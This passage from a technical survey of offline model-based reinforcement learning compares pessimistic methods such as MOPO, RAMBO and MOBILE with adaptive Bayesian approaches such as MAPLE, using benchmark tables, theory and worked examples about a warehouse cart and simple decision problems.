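V is the policy's value in the model, and the expectation is taken over recorded steps. The second term favours models that give high probability to the recorded outcomes. To lower V, training makes an imagined outcome less probable if it was better than the policy's value estimate, and more probable if it was worse. When λ is small, such as 0.0003, the data mostly determine the model's predictions wherever there are records. The cart's model keeps predicting about 0.5 m/s after slow braking, but its prediction for fast braking drifts towards a skid into the shelf because no record contradicts it.

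RAMBO's scores across the 12 D4RL datasets totaled 826, compared with 773 for MOReL. Without the adversarial updates, RAMBO's total fell to 694. But on some datasets the best setting was λ = 0, which adds no pessimism beyond the use of short rollouts. Rigter and colleagues suggest working out which problems don't need the added pessimism.

### MOBILE and VIPO: uncertainty about values

A large difference between two predictions may have little effect on the outcome. In an empty aisle, it matters little whether a braking cart slows to 0.8 m/s or 3.2 m/s, but close to a shelf the same difference determines whether it crashes. MOBILE, which Sun, Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses each model to predict the next state, computes the value of each predicted state, and penalises the action by the spread of those values. It would penalise only the braking near the shelf, while MOReL would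 treat both cases the same.

VIPO changes how the model is trained. Chen and colleagues estimate the value of the recorded behaviour twice, once directly from the data (V_data) and once from transitions that the model generates (V_model). An accurate model would make the two agree, so they add the squared difference to the usual training loss:

loss = −E[ log T(s′, r | s, a) ] + λ E[ ( V_data(s) − V_model(s) )² ]

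An existing method such as MOPO or MOBILE then trains the policy with the improved model and keeps its usual penalty. VIPO reduced prediction error by about 30% on steps held out from the same datasets, which shows better accuracy inside the support but is little evidence of better accuracy outside it.

The next table averages the scores that Chen and colleagues collected over the three D4RL robots.

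| Data | MOReL | MOPO (retrained) | RAMBO | MOBILE | VIPO with MOBILE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | 38.8 | 25.9 | 21.6 | 29.7 | 32.0 |
| medium | 71.8 | 73.3 | 83.3 | 89.6 | 93.6 |
| medium-replay | 61.2 | 87.1 | 85.8 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| medium-expert | 85.9 | 95.1 | 80.1 | 112.0 | 113.6 |
| All 12 datasets | 64.4 | 70.3 | 67.7 | 80.0 | 83.6 |

Progress has been large on data that contain competent behaviour, but on the random data MOReL, from 2020, still has the highest average in the table. The methods are also hard to compare because scores depend on implementation and settings. MOPO averages 70.3 here, as retrained for the MOBILE paper, but 34.5 in the table that Rigter and colleagues published for the same version of the datasets. That difference is larger than any between the methods in the table.

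On NeoRL, a benchmark with the same three robots and three levels of data quality, MOBILE averaged 60.7 alone and 73.3 with VIPO. Pessimistic models have done much worse on AntMaze, a set of D4RL tasks in which a four-legged robot earns a reward only if it reaches a goal in a maze. MOPO, MOReL and MOBILE all scored zero in published tests. Rigter and colleagues suggest that model-based policies may be too aggressive and run into walls. LEQ, a 2024 method that gives more weight to low estimates of return, averaged 61.0 on six of these tasks. Replacing its model with VIPO's raised the average to 64.9, but the score on one of the largest mazes fell from 55.8 to 26.5.

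### Penalties in training and checks at run time

MOReL, MOPO, RAMBO and MOBILE produce static policies. These methods use the ensemble only during training, so nothing measures uncertainty while the policy is in use. If someone pushes the cart to 4 m/s, the policy outputs whatever action its network computes for that state, even though it was trained to avoid the state and may have had little practice in it.

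Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, make the same distinction between ways of using a model. A planner queries the model before each action, so it can reject a plan whose outcome is uncertain. A policy trained on imagined experience may never use the model after training, but it keeps the biases it learned from that experience. A safety filter is another run-time check, which replaces actions that could lead to failure before they pass from the policy to the machine.

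Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, build a filter that avoids both failure and uncertainty. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, is designed for agents that continue to collect data, and it works as follows:

1. An ensemble learns the transitions from an initial dataset. A state-action pair counts as certain if the epistemic uncertainty of its predicted next state is below a threshold.
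2. The user defines failure, for example a walking robot falling over.
3. A filter network trains entirely in the learned model. It earns 1 point for each step that is both safe and certain. If a step is unsafe or uncertain, the rollout ends with a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), or 100 points if γ is 0.99. A further small cost discourages it from forbidding more actions than necessary.
4. In use, the control policy proposes an action. The filter network looks at the state and draws a boundary through the space of possible actions. A proposal on the permitted side goes ahead. Otherwise the filter substitutes the nearest permitted action.
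5. The new experience goes into the dataset, and the models, filter and control policy all train again. As the certain region grows, the filter becomes less strict.

The boundary takes a simple form. The filter network outputs a vector u with as many numbers as an action has and a length between 0 and 1. Its direction w = u/‖u‖ points towards the permitted actions, and its length sets how many to forbid. An action a is permitted if

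w · a ≥ (2‖u‖ − 1) ‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of w's entries. The cart's action is a single number from −1 (full brake) to 1 (full acceleration). If the network outputs −0.6, then w is −1 and the rule becomes −a ≥ 0.2, so the cart must brake with at least 20% of full force. A proposal to accelerate at 0.5 becomes −0.2, and a proposal to brake at −0.7 goes through unchanged.

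In simulated tests with a cart that balances a pole and with a walking robot, Dyna-SAuR performed as well as or better than established safe learning methods and reduced failures during training by a factor of at least 100. The filter learned during training which actions lead to uncertain regions, so it can check every action without comparing the ensemble's predictions while the robot moves. Eisele and colleagues note that the filter's safety depends on how accurate the model is wherever it counts as certain. A filter trained only on a fixed dataset would also never become less strict.

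### What the theory guarantees

Jin and colleagues give the clearest argument for pessimism. They split a policy's shortfall into optimisation error, a lack of information about the best policy in the data, and "spurious correlation", which arises when a poor action looks good by chance. Pessimism can remove the effect of spurious correlation, although no method can supply the missing information.

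In a simple example, a slot machine has one arm that has paid out on 60% of 10,000 pulls, and 20 more arms with only four pulls each. If each of the 20 really pays out half the time, the chance that at least one has paid out on all four pulls is about 72%. An agent that picks the arm with the highest average would then choose that one. If the agent first subtracts a margin of 1/√n from each average, where n is the number of pulls, the well-tested arm scores 0.6 − 0.01 = 0.59 and the lucky one scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the agent correctly picks the well-tested arm.

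Pessimistic value iteration applies this idea to problems with many steps. It works backwards from the last step and subtracts a penalty each time it estimates a value:

Q(s, a) = estimated reward + estimated value of the next state − Γ(s, a)

*Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) gives a version for problems with few enough states to count visits. Its Γ shrinks with the square root of the number of visits and grows with the length of the task.

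Jin and colleagues prove that the resulting policy's shortfall depends only on how well the data cover the states and actions of the best policy, so poor coverage of bad actions does no harm. They assume that the data come from the environment in which the agent will act and that, with high probability, Γ is at least as large as the estimation error. They need no minimum coverage. They construct such a penalty for linear MDPs, in which rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features. Their method is minimax optimal for these problems, up to factors that depend on the number of features and steps, so no method has a much better worst-case guarantee. No comparable penalty has been proven to work for neural networks, so the theorem supports MOPO's general idea more than its formula.

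Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, allow almost any kind of model. They choose the policy with the best return in its worst plausible model, the same problem that RAMBO later approximated. Their guarantee compares this policy with any other policy π that the data cover. Coverage here means a limit on the ratio

C = max over (s, a) of [ how often π visits (s, a) / how often (s, a) appears in the data ]

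The guaranteed gap grows at most with the square root of C. If π spends 10% of its time on something that makes up 0.1% of the data, then C is at least 100 and the bound can be ten times as large as with perfect coverage. If π relies on an action that never appears in the data, C is infinite and this form of the guarantee gives no finite bound.

Earlier results often needed the data to cover every possible policy, so partial coverage is a much weaker requirement. But Uehara and Sun also assume that the set of candidate models includes an exact model of the real environment, which nobody can check from the data, and that the worst plausible model can be found. RAMBO searches for that model with alternating updates, which are not guaranteed to find it.

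### Pessimism is not the only optimal rule

A proof that pessimism is minimax optimal leaves open whether other rules are too. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, study an agent that must choose one arm of a slot machine from past data. Each arm gets a score:

score = average payout + α × margin of error

The rule is pessimistic when α is negative, optimistic when α is positive, and uses only the averages when α = 0. Xiao and colleagues prove that all three kinds of rule are minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor if α is not too extreme.

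The pessimistic and optimistic rules each have their own worst case. Suppose an arm has been pulled only four times. The pessimistic rule does badly if that arm is really the best, and the optimistic rule does badly if it is really poor. The same margin of error limits both losses, so a criterion based only on the worst case cannot separate the two rules. The result assumes that the number of pulls of each arm was fixed in advance. It also covers only a single choice with no later states, so there are no compounding errors and no model to exploit.

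Xiao and colleagues do not conclude that the rules are equally good in practice. They propose another criterion, which allows larger losses on problems where the best arm's value is hard to estimate, and pessimism does better under it. In effect, this criterion gives the most weight to cases where the data cover the best action well. That makes sense for records of skilled drivers or doctors, where the best actions probably appear often, but it is harder to defend for the random D4RL data, where good actions are rare.

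Uehara and Sun also analyse a method with no penalty and no worst-case model. It repeatedly draws a model from the posterior and improves the policy slightly in that model. Under partial coverage it also learns a nearly optimal policy, but its guarantee holds on average over environments drawn from the prior. A pessimist wants a guarantee for the particular environment where the agent will act, even if that environment is an unlucky draw.

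## The case for adapting to the environment the agent finds

Pessimistic training gives a low value to actions missing from the data, and the policy doesn't revise that value after training. Supporters of adaptive policies object that the outcome of such an action is uncertain, not necessarily bad, and that an agent can observe the outcome by trying the action. They argue that training should therefore prepare the policy for every outcome consistent with the data, so that it can respond to the one that occurs.

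Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, give the example of a driver who learns to cross a city from recorded trips. Nearly all the trips follow main roads, but a few suggest that a side street is quicker. A pessimistic policy keeps to the main roads. A static policy with no safeguard takes the side street and stays on it even if it is jammed. An adaptive policy starts down the side street and turns back if the traffic is bad. In their conference talk, Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues summed up the pessimistic rule as "Do the thing you know best" and argued that an agent able to change its mind can do better. But they would expect adaptation to bring no improvement over the main roads if no recorded trip had used the side street.

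### From a posterior to a decision problem

The mathematics is older than offline reinforcement learning. Duff and Barto (1996), in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, studied how an agent should act to maximize its reward while still learning about an unknown MDP. In his doctoral dissertation, *Optimal learning*, Duff (2002) worked on ways to compute this behaviour for Bayes-adaptive MDPs, whose state includes the agent's belief. Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues apply this theory to an agent that begins with a dataset D.

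The agent starts with a prior P(M), the probability it gives to each possible environment M before it has any data. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior:

P(M | D) ∝ P(M) × P(D | M)

P(D | M) is the probability that environment M would have produced the recorded outcomes, given the recorded states and actions. The warehouse cart's logs, for example, are equally probable whether its brakes grip or slip at high speed. If the prior puts 70% on gripping and 30% on slipping, the posterior therefore keeps the same probabilities.

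The policy should maximise J(π), the same average return as in training on sampled environments, with the posterior in place of p(M). While the agent acts, its belief b starts at the posterior, and Bayes' rule turns it into a new belief b′ after each step. The best achievable value then satisfies a Bellman equation over pairs of state and belief:

V(s, b) = max over a of Σ_M b(M) E_M[ r + γ V(s′, b′) ]

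The agent values each action by averaging over the environments it considers possible, weighted by its belief b, and over the chance outcomes within each one. The value of the next step depends on the updated belief b′, so an action's value includes the benefit of what its result will reveal. This benefit, called the value of information, comes entirely from the extra reward the agent can earn by acting on the evidence, so an observation that could not change any later action has none. If an action has the same outcome probabilities in all the environments, b′ equals b and the agent learns nothing about which environment it is in.

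Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues prove that some optimal policy depends only on the current state and the belief. The agent can discard the rest of its history because the belief already contains all the information from that history that is relevant to future reward.

### A five-state example

*Offline Model-based Adaptable Policy Learning* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the choice with five states. From A, the agent always moves to B. At B it can take action α, which returns it to A, or action β, which the data do not cover. β leads to either C1 or C2, the same one every time. From there the agent passes through D and back to A. Arriving at A earns 1 point, arriving at C1 earns 100 and arriving at C2 loses 20. B and D earn nothing.

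Suppose the agent is at B, the discount factor is 0.9 and p is the probability that β leads to C1. An agent that always takes α earns 1 point now and another every two steps:

1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) = 5.3

Two α loops take four steps and earn 1 twice. One β loop also takes four steps, but earns either 100 or −20, then 1. One β loop therefore earns 99 more or 21 less than two α loops, and the agent is back at B at the same time.

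If β turns out to lead to C1, an adaptive agent keeps taking it and gains 99 every four steps, which is worth 99 / (1 − 0.9⁴) = 287.9. If β leads to C2, the agent loses 21 once and returns to α. Trying β is worthwhile when

287.9 p > 21 (1 − p), so p > 21 / 308.9 = 6.8%

A static policy can't stop taking β after a bad result. If it takes β at all, it takes it on every visit, and each loop changes its reward by 99p − 21(1 − p) on average. That is positive only if p > 21/120, or 17.5%.

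Choosing at random doesn't lower this threshold. Suppose a static policy takes β with probability q on each visit, and let c = 120p − 20 be the average reward for arriving at C1 or C2. Its average value V satisfies

V = q (c + 0.81 + 0.6561 V) + (1 − q) (1 + 0.81 V)

which gives

V = [ 1 + q (c − 0.19) ] / [ 0.19 + 0.1539 q ]

As q goes from 0 to 1, this fraction either only rises or only falls, so the best choice is q = 0 (never) or q = 1 (always). It falls whenever c is below 1, which again means p is below 17.5%.

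A policy optimized for the worst plausible environment is optimized for C2, so it never tries β, however unlikely C2 is. The table compares the options.

| Behaviour | Value if β leads to C1 | Value if β leads to C2 | Average if p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always α | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Always β | 293.1 | −55.8 | −20.9 |
| Try β once, then choose | 293.1 | −15.7 | 15.2 |
| Know the answer from the start | 293.1 | 5.3 | 34.1 |

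At p = 10%, the first try loses 9 points on average if the agent ignores what it learns (0.1 × 99 − 0.9 × 21 = −9). Using that information adds 18.9 points on average, because there is a 10% chance that later β loops add 188.9. The net gain over always taking α is therefore 9.9 points.

The threshold depends heavily on how much time the agent has left to use what it learns. With γ = 0.99, it falls from 6.8% to 0.8%. An agent that will visit B only once needs p to exceed 17.5%, like the static policy, because it will have no chance to use what it learned. Action α leaves the belief unchanged, so if β is worth trying at a later visit, it is worth trying now.

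### What probing costs

Chen, Yu and colleagues propose an idealised procedure for problems like this one. Before deployment, the agent builds a model for every possible result of the untested actions and learns the best policy for each model. After deployment, it takes an untested action, discards the models that don't match the result, and repeats this until one policy remains.

Their Theorem 1 compares this adaptive policy πₐ with a cautious policy π꜀ that never leaves the support of the data:

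J(πₐ) − J(π꜀) ≥ Δ_c − Δ_p − γᴺ⁺¹ Δ_s

All the returns are for the real environment, and the terms on the right mean the following:

- Δ_c is how much the cautious policy loses compared with the optimal policy.
- Δ_p is how much reward the agent gives up while it probes, compared with the optimal policy over the same steps.
- N is the largest number of steps the agent may need to identify the environment.
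- Δ_s is how much less valuable the agent's situation is after probing than it would have been under the optimal policy.

In the five-state example, if β leads to C1, the cautious policy loses 287.9 and probing loses nothing, because β is also the optimal action. If β leads to C2, the cautious policy is optimal, so Δ_c is 0, and probing loses 21. Δ_s is 0 in both cases, so the bound is either 287.9 or −21. The average of these values, weighted by p and 1 − p, is zero at the same 6.8% threshold as before.

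The right-hand side can be negative, so the theorem does not show that adapting is better in general. Chen, Yu and colleagues conclude that adapting is worthwhile when a cautious policy is far from optimal. It is less beneficial when mistakes are heavily penalized or easily lead to low-value states, such as unsafe ones that tend to end the episode. The theorem also requires the set of models to include the real environment, since otherwise the agent can discard every model without finding the right policy.

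The idealised procedure does not account for these losses and takes the untested action regardless of the odds. At p = 1%, trying β loses 17.9 points on average, so a policy that maximises average return over the posterior would not try it. The Bayesian position therefore does not favour actions merely because they are untested.

A small game in the same paper shows that training on average return can lead an agent to probe its environment without being told to. The agent makes five moves. On each move, it can enter a familiar room worth 1 point or an unknown room worth 10, 0 or −10 points per visit, a value that stays fixed throughout the game. Chen, Yu and colleagues trained a recurrent policy on equal numbers of the three versions of the game. It learned to enter the unknown room first and then repeat whichever choice was better. This averages 16 points, compared with 5 for always choosing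 the familiar room and 20 for an agent that knows the unknown room's value in advance. In the −10 version, however, the trained policy ends with −6 points, while always choosing the familiar room still earns 5.

### Why a fully observed environment calls for memory

Any single MDP has an optimal static policy, because the current state contains everything that affects what happens next. This is no longer guaranteed when the agent has to do well on average over several MDPs. In the five-state example, B looks the same before and after the agent visits C2, but the best action there changes. The agent can act differently the second time only if its policy uses a memory of the visit or a belief that reflects it.

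*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) describes the problem as an epistemic POMDP. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, is a decision problem in which the agent observes only part of the state. In the epistemic version, each whole episode takes place in a single environment M, drawn from the posterior. The full state is the pair (s, M), and the agent observes only s. The Bayes-adaptive MDP describes the same problem but replaces the hidden M with the agent's belief about M.

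The epistemic POMDP represents the agent's own uncertainty about the environment. The real environment is a single MDP, and the agent can observe its state in full. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues prove that a policy's return in the epistemic POMDP equals its expected return in the real environment, if that environment is drawn from the prior. They judge a policy by one test episode, so if the agent gives up reward to explore, it has to make up the loss before that episode ends.

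They demonstrated the problem with an image-guessing game based on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing pictures in ten categories. The agent receives a picture and guesses its category. A correct guess ends the episode. A wrong guess loses the agent 1 point, and it guesses again on the same picture, for up to 20 guesses. The researchers trained an agent on 10,000 pictures with DQN, a standard algorithm that learns a static policy, and tested it on new pictures. When its first guess was wrong, it repeated that guess until it had used all 20.

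The researchers compared the DQN agent with one that guessed at random after a first mistake and another that tried the categories from most to least probable. All three did equally well on the training pictures, but the DQN agent did worst on new ones. If a first guess is wrong on 15% of new pictures, for example, repeating it loses 20 points on each of those, or 3 points per new picture on average. Trying the categories in order loses at most 9 points on a picture, because after nine wrong guesses only the right answer is left.

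Random choice can help a static policy here, although it did not help in the five-state example. Suppose the agent gives a picture an 80% chance of being a coat and a 20% chance of being a shirt. Without a time limit, a policy that always guesses "coat" will be wrong forever if the picture shows a shirt. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues show that the best static policy picks each label with a probability proportional to the square root of its posterior probability. It therefore guesses "coat" two-thirds of the time and makes 0.8 wrong guesses on average. An agent with memory guesses "coat" first and then "shirt" if that was wrong, which averages 0.2 wrong guesses.

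The best behaviour under uncertainty can also be behaviour that isn't the best in any of the possible environments. For example, testing the cart's brakes gave the highest average return, although an agent that already knew its brakes would never have tested them. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues prove that this can happen with static policies too. Suppose one action earns 1 point in environment A and loses 2 in B, another does the reverse, and a third earns nothing in either. If A and B are equally probable, the best static policy always takes the third action, even though that action isn't optimal in either environment.

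A policy can be optimal in nearly all the environments in the posterior and still do very badly on average. If an action earns 1 point in 99% of them and loses 200 in the rest, its average is 0.99 − 2 = −1.01. A Bayesian agent that could not try the action safely would avoid it, as a pessimistic agent would.

### The Procgen experiments

In a short essay, *Why generalization in RL is difficult*, Ghosh (2021) extends the argument to mazes. The agent sees the whole maze from above. But if a static policy misreads a new maze and walks into a wall, the picture doesn't change, so the policy walks into the wall again. The agent can see which maze it is in, but it is still uncertain about what its actions will do there.

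Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues tested an approximate remedy on Procgen, a set of computer-generated games in which agents train on some levels and are tested on new ones. Their method, LEEP, trains four policies on different random samples of the same 200 training levels, so that each sample stands for one draw from the posterior. Each policy is trained to earn a high return on its own levels, with a penalty for differing from a combined policy. The combined policy takes the highest probability that any of the four assigns to each action, then rescales these probabilities to sum to 1.

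The researchers compared LEEP with PPO, a standard online algorithm, and with a version of PPO with recurrent memory. The table gives average returns on new levels after 25 million training steps.

| Game | PPO | PPO with memory | LEEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.11 | 5.25 | 6.53 |
| Heist | 2.84 | 2.83 | 3.73 |
| Bigfish | 3.89 | 2.74 | 4.16 |
| Dodgeball | 1.68 | 1.57 | 1.69 |

LEEP's lead is clear in Maze and Heist but not in Bigfish, where PPO's score varied by about 1.6 points between training runs, far more than the gap between the methods. Larger ensembles helped in Maze, where the return on new levels rose from 5.11 with one policy to 5.85 with two, 6.53 with four and 6.91 with eight.

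These results support training on samples from a posterior more than adaptation, because LEEP's final policy is static. It does better because it acts more randomly where its four members disagree, which helps it escape situations where a deterministic policy would repeat a mistake. LEEP also plays the training levels as it learns, so it is not an offline method.

Adding memory to PPO did not clearly improve performance in any of the games. The recurrent network could identify its training level more than 99% of the time, but the picture already contained that information, so there was nothing left to infer during an episode. A policy learns to use its memory only if its training environments differ in ways that the current state does not reveal and that affect which action is best.

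### How far a static policy can fall behind

Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues state in Theorem 4.1 that the best policy for offline reinforcement learning is adaptive in general, and that on some problems every static policy does far worse. This includes pessimistic static policies, so making a static policy more cautious cannot close the gap on those problems.

The proof uses a row of positions numbered from −n to n. The agent starts at 0 and moves one place left or right at each step. It loses 1 point per step until it finds the exit, which is at one of the two ends. No recorded trip reached either end, so the agent gives each end a probability of one half of being the exit.

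An adaptive agent walks to the right end and, if there is no exit, turns around and walks to the left end. This takes n steps in one environment and 3n in the other, for an average return of −2n.

A static policy has a fixed probability of moving right at each position. To do well on average, it has to reach both ends reasonably quickly. A policy that nearly always moves right soon reaches the right-hand end, but it can take extremely long to reach an exit on the left. The proof expresses this trade-off through the ratio ℓ between the chances of moving right and left at a position. The time to walk right and come back includes products of these ratios and the inverses of those products. For any positive x, x + 1/x is at least 2 and equals 2 only when x is 1, so the lower bound on the walking time is smallest when the agent is equally likely to move left or right. These random steps mostly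 cancel out, so covering a distance of n takes on the order of n² steps.

The best static policy therefore has a return of at most −n²/2. For n = 100, the adaptive agent needs 200 steps on average, while every static policy needs at least 5,000. The ratio between them grows without limit as n increases.

The result shows that such problems exist, but not how common they are among real datasets. The example problem was built to make memory as useful as possible. The agent can always turn back, one end certainly has an exit, and a wrong guess only wastes time. The theorem also compares adaptive policies only with static ones, so it is not evidence against a policy that is both cautious and adaptive.

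### Dependence on the prior

The Bayesian argument needs a probability for each possible environment, but the data cannot determine these probabilities when they do not distinguish between the environments. In the five-state example, no record includes β, so the prior determines the posterior probability of C1. Two agents can reason correctly from the same data and still act differently, since an agent whose prior gives C1 a probability of 5% never tries β, while one whose prior gives it 10% tries β immediately.

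An agent with a wrong prior can lose points. If it believes p is 10% but only 2% of such untested actions lead to something like C1, each try loses 14.8 points on average. The proof that performance in the epistemic POMDP equals real performance assumes that the real environment comes from the prior, and nobody can check this from the dataset. A pessimist may therefore prefer a guarantee that holds for every plausible environment, even if the average is lower.

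Supporters of adaptation can answer that caution also involves a judgement about probability. In the five-state example, always taking α is the right choice only if the chance of C1 is below 6.8%. Users of a pessimistic method make that judgement when they set its penalty weight or threshold, which is also hard to set from the data. Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues criticise such methods for being sensitive to these settings.

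The agent can correct an overly optimistic prior through test experience, because it tries β, reaches C2 and stops, losing 21 points only once. It corrects an overly pessimistic prior only if it comes across the evidence by accident, because it never takes the action that would prove the prior wrong. This asymmetry favours trying β as long as a bad result is tolerable, but it doesn't justify trying an action that might wreck the machine.

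### The difficulty of exact solutions

Duff and Barto point out that the general problem is intractable even with a perfect prior. Slot-machine problems are an important exception, because the Gittins index scores each arm using only that arm's own record, and the best choice is the arm with the highest score. Duff and Barto proposed using these problems as local approximations to a full MDP.

The five-state example is easy because the agent's belief can take only three values: the original p, 0 and 1. In most problems, different histories lead to different beliefs. With three actions and ten outcomes for each, there are 30⁵, or about 24 million, possible histories after five steps. D4RL episodes are far longer, and their states and actions are continuous.

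Another obstacle is that the posterior cannot be obtained accurately in most applications of interest, according to Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues. Practical methods therefore replace it with an ensemble. MAPLE, from Chen, Yu and colleagues, uses an ensemble of transition models, while APE-V, from Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues, uses one of value functions.

A small ensemble may leave out the possibility that makes a probe worthwhile. Suppose C1 has a posterior probability of 10% and each model in the ensemble is an independent draw from the posterior. This is a generous assumption for neural networks trained on the same data. The chance that none of five models predicts C1 is 0.9⁵, or 59%. With 20 models it is 12%. An agent trained on an ensemble without C1 would have no reason to try β, even though β is worth trying according to the exact calculation.

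## Three adaptive algorithms for offline data: MAPLE, APE-V and MoDAP

Nobody can compute the exact posterior and belief for a robot, so three algorithms published between 2021 and 2024 replace them with sets of neural networks.

| | What stands for the possible environments | What stands for the belief | What the policy trains on | Remaining pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPLE | 14 transition models (200 in a larger version) | Memory of a recurrent network | Recorded steps and rollouts of 10 or 20 steps | Weaker penalty, short rollouts |
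| APE-V | Several value functions | One weight per value function | Recorded steps only | On D4RL, the lowest of several value estimates |
| MoDAP | 5 or 10 transition models, retrained along with the policy | Memory of a recurrent network | Recorded steps and short rollouts | Short rollouts |

### MAPLE: one model per rollout

MAPLE starts from the idealised procedure in which an agent learns the best policy for every possible model, tries untested actions and discards the models that its observations contradict. Learning a separate policy for each model is wasteful because the policies would behave almost identically wherever there are data, and with continuous states there are infinitely many possible models. Chen, Yu and colleagues therefore train a single policy that takes as input the current state and a context vector z, a short list of numbers that should reflect which model the agent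 is in. A recurrent network, the encoder, computes z from the states and actions so far.

Training works as follows:

1. Train 20 transition models on the dataset and keep 14.
2. Pick one model at random and a starting state from the dataset, along with the memory the encoder would have at that point in the recording.
3. Run the policy in that model for up to ten steps. At each step, the encoder updates z from the new state and the last action, and the policy chooses an action from the state and z.
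4. Subtract a penalty λu(s, a) from each predicted reward, as in MOPO but usually with a smaller λ. End the rollout early if the predicted state leaves a plausible range.
5. Update the encoder and policy with soft actor-critic, using both imagined and recorded steps, and repeat from step 2.

The model has to stay the same throughout a rollout. If it changed at every step, the robot's response to one action would carry no information about its response to the next, and the encoder would have nothing to learn. The encoder never receives the model's identity and, as in RL², learns to tell models apart only where doing so raises the return.

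Training of this kind did produce probing in the small game with one familiar room and one unknown room, where the policy matched the ideal procedure's average return. But the game has only three versions, and the policy was trained on all of them. The game also involves no learned models and no penalty for the adaptive policy.

The full algorithm departs from the Bayesian objective in several ways. It weights the 14 networks equally, regardless of their posterior probabilities. Its rollouts last ten steps, while D4RL episodes last up to 1,000, so the learned value function has to capture most of the benefit of an early discovery. Its penalty also discourages actions with uncertain outcomes, which a Bayesian agent might want to try. In the five-state example, trying β at p = 10% gained 9.9 points on average, but a penalty of more than about 8.3 points each time the agent takes β would make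 it not worth trying. The penalty stays the same even after the agent has seen where β leads, because it depends on the models' predictions and not on the agent's belief.

Chen, Yu and colleagues present the penalty and the short rollouts as compromises. Covering every transition outside the support would take a very large ensemble, so they use both to limit how far the policy strays from the data. The penalty uses MOPO's measure of uncertainty and has the same weaknesses.

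### MAPLE's results on D4RL

The most useful comparison in the MAPLE experiments is with a version of MOPO that uses the same ensemble size, rollout length and penalty weight as MAPLE but has a static policy. The table shows the normalised scores for each robot, averaged over its four datasets.

| | MOPO | MOPO with MAPLE's settings | MAPLE | MAPLE-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 27.3 | 35.8 | 57.1 | 71.5 |
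| HalfCheetah | 48.5 | 32.8 | 52.8 | 53.7 |
| Hopper | 32.7 | 33.9 | 40.4 | 58.8 |
| All 12 datasets | 36.2 | 34.2 | 50.1 | 61.3 |

MAPLE scored higher than the original MOPO on 10 of the 12 datasets. It scored higher than the control on 11 and tied on the other, so looser settings alone do not explain its advantage. Each result is an average of only three training runs, and some scores varied by more than ten points between runs. MOPO's published scores are also lower than those of later retrained versions, so MAPLE's lead over the control is better evidence for adaptive training than its lead over the original MOPO.

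An adaptive policy also needed the other parts of the algorithm to score well. *Offline Model-based Adaptable Policy Learning for Decision-making in Out-of-Support Regions*, a longer journal version of the MAPLE paper by Chen, Luo and colleagues, replaced MAPLE's encoder with one trained in the style of VariBAD. With this encoder, MAPLE averaged 55.0 over the eight Walker2d and HalfCheetah datasets, the same as the original. VariBAD without MAPLE's penalty and other safeguards averaged 15.2.

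MAPLE was weakest on Hopper. On the medium-expert data it scored 42.5, while behaviour cloning, which copies the recorded actions, scored 111.9. On the medium data it scored 21.1, compared with 29.0 for behaviour cloning and 58.0 for conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the estimated values of actions missing from the data. Chen, Yu and colleagues suggest that Hopper, a one-legged robot, is unstable enough to need more varied data, and that their finite ensemble of models may not have covered the robot's real behaviour. On the more varied medium-replay data, MAPLE scored 87.5, the highest of any method they compared.

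The pattern was similar on NeoRL, whose datasets come from more cautious policies. With 50 models, MAPLE was the best model-based method on five of six datasets, but behaviour cloning beat it on the medium-quality data for Walker2d and Hopper.

### Ensemble size and rollout length

Longer rollouts take the policy further from the data, where it meets more ways in which the models can differ. Chen, Luo and colleagues varied the rollout length and the number of models on the Walker2d medium dataset:

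| | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 models | 65.6 | 41.2 | 6.2 |
| 200 models | 79.5 | 80.2 | 83.5 |

With 50 models, the policies earned about the same reward per step in the learned models at all three lengths, but their real performance collapsed. Chen, Luo and colleagues conclude that the policy overfitted to the 50 models, learning what to do in each of them, and that the encoder could not produce a useful context for a real robot that matched none of them.

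Shortening the rollouts is an alternative to enlarging the ensemble. In another set of runs on the same data, 50 models with five-step rollouts scored 82.6, as good as 200 models with longer rollouts. Those runs also gave 79.4 for 50 models with ten-step rollouts, compared with 65.6 in the table, so a difference of about ten points between two settings may mean little. The fall to 6.2 is much too large for such variation to explain.

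The amount of caution needed also depends on the robot. With 50 models, 40-step rollouts and a penalty weight of only 0.05, MAPLE scored 69.0 on the HalfCheetah medium-replay data, its best result in those tests. The same settings gave 6.5 on Walker2d medium. HalfCheetah episodes never end early, however badly the robot moves, while Walker2d and Hopper lose all further reward if they fall. Chen, Luo and colleagues think HalfCheetah therefore tolerates both failed probes and mistakes by the encoder.

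MAPLE-200 uses 200 models and rollouts of 20 steps on nearly all datasets. Its largest gains were on medium-expert data, where the Hopper score rose from 42.5 to 95.3 and the Walker2d score from 73.8 to 107.0, though HalfCheetah fell from 63.5 to 55.4. On Hopper, MAPLE-200 also uses a penalty weight of 1 instead of 0.25, so the larger ensemble may not account for the whole improvement. With 50 models and ten-step rollouts, the same change in penalty raised the Hopper medium-expert score only from 46.5 to 55.2, which suggests that most of the gain did not come from the penalty. MAPLE-200 still scored below behaviour cloning on Hopper medium-expert and below CQL on Hopper medium.

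Training took ten times as long as for the original MAPLE. Chen, Yu and colleagues expect diminishing returns from adding more models, because it becomes hard to get different ones just by training more.

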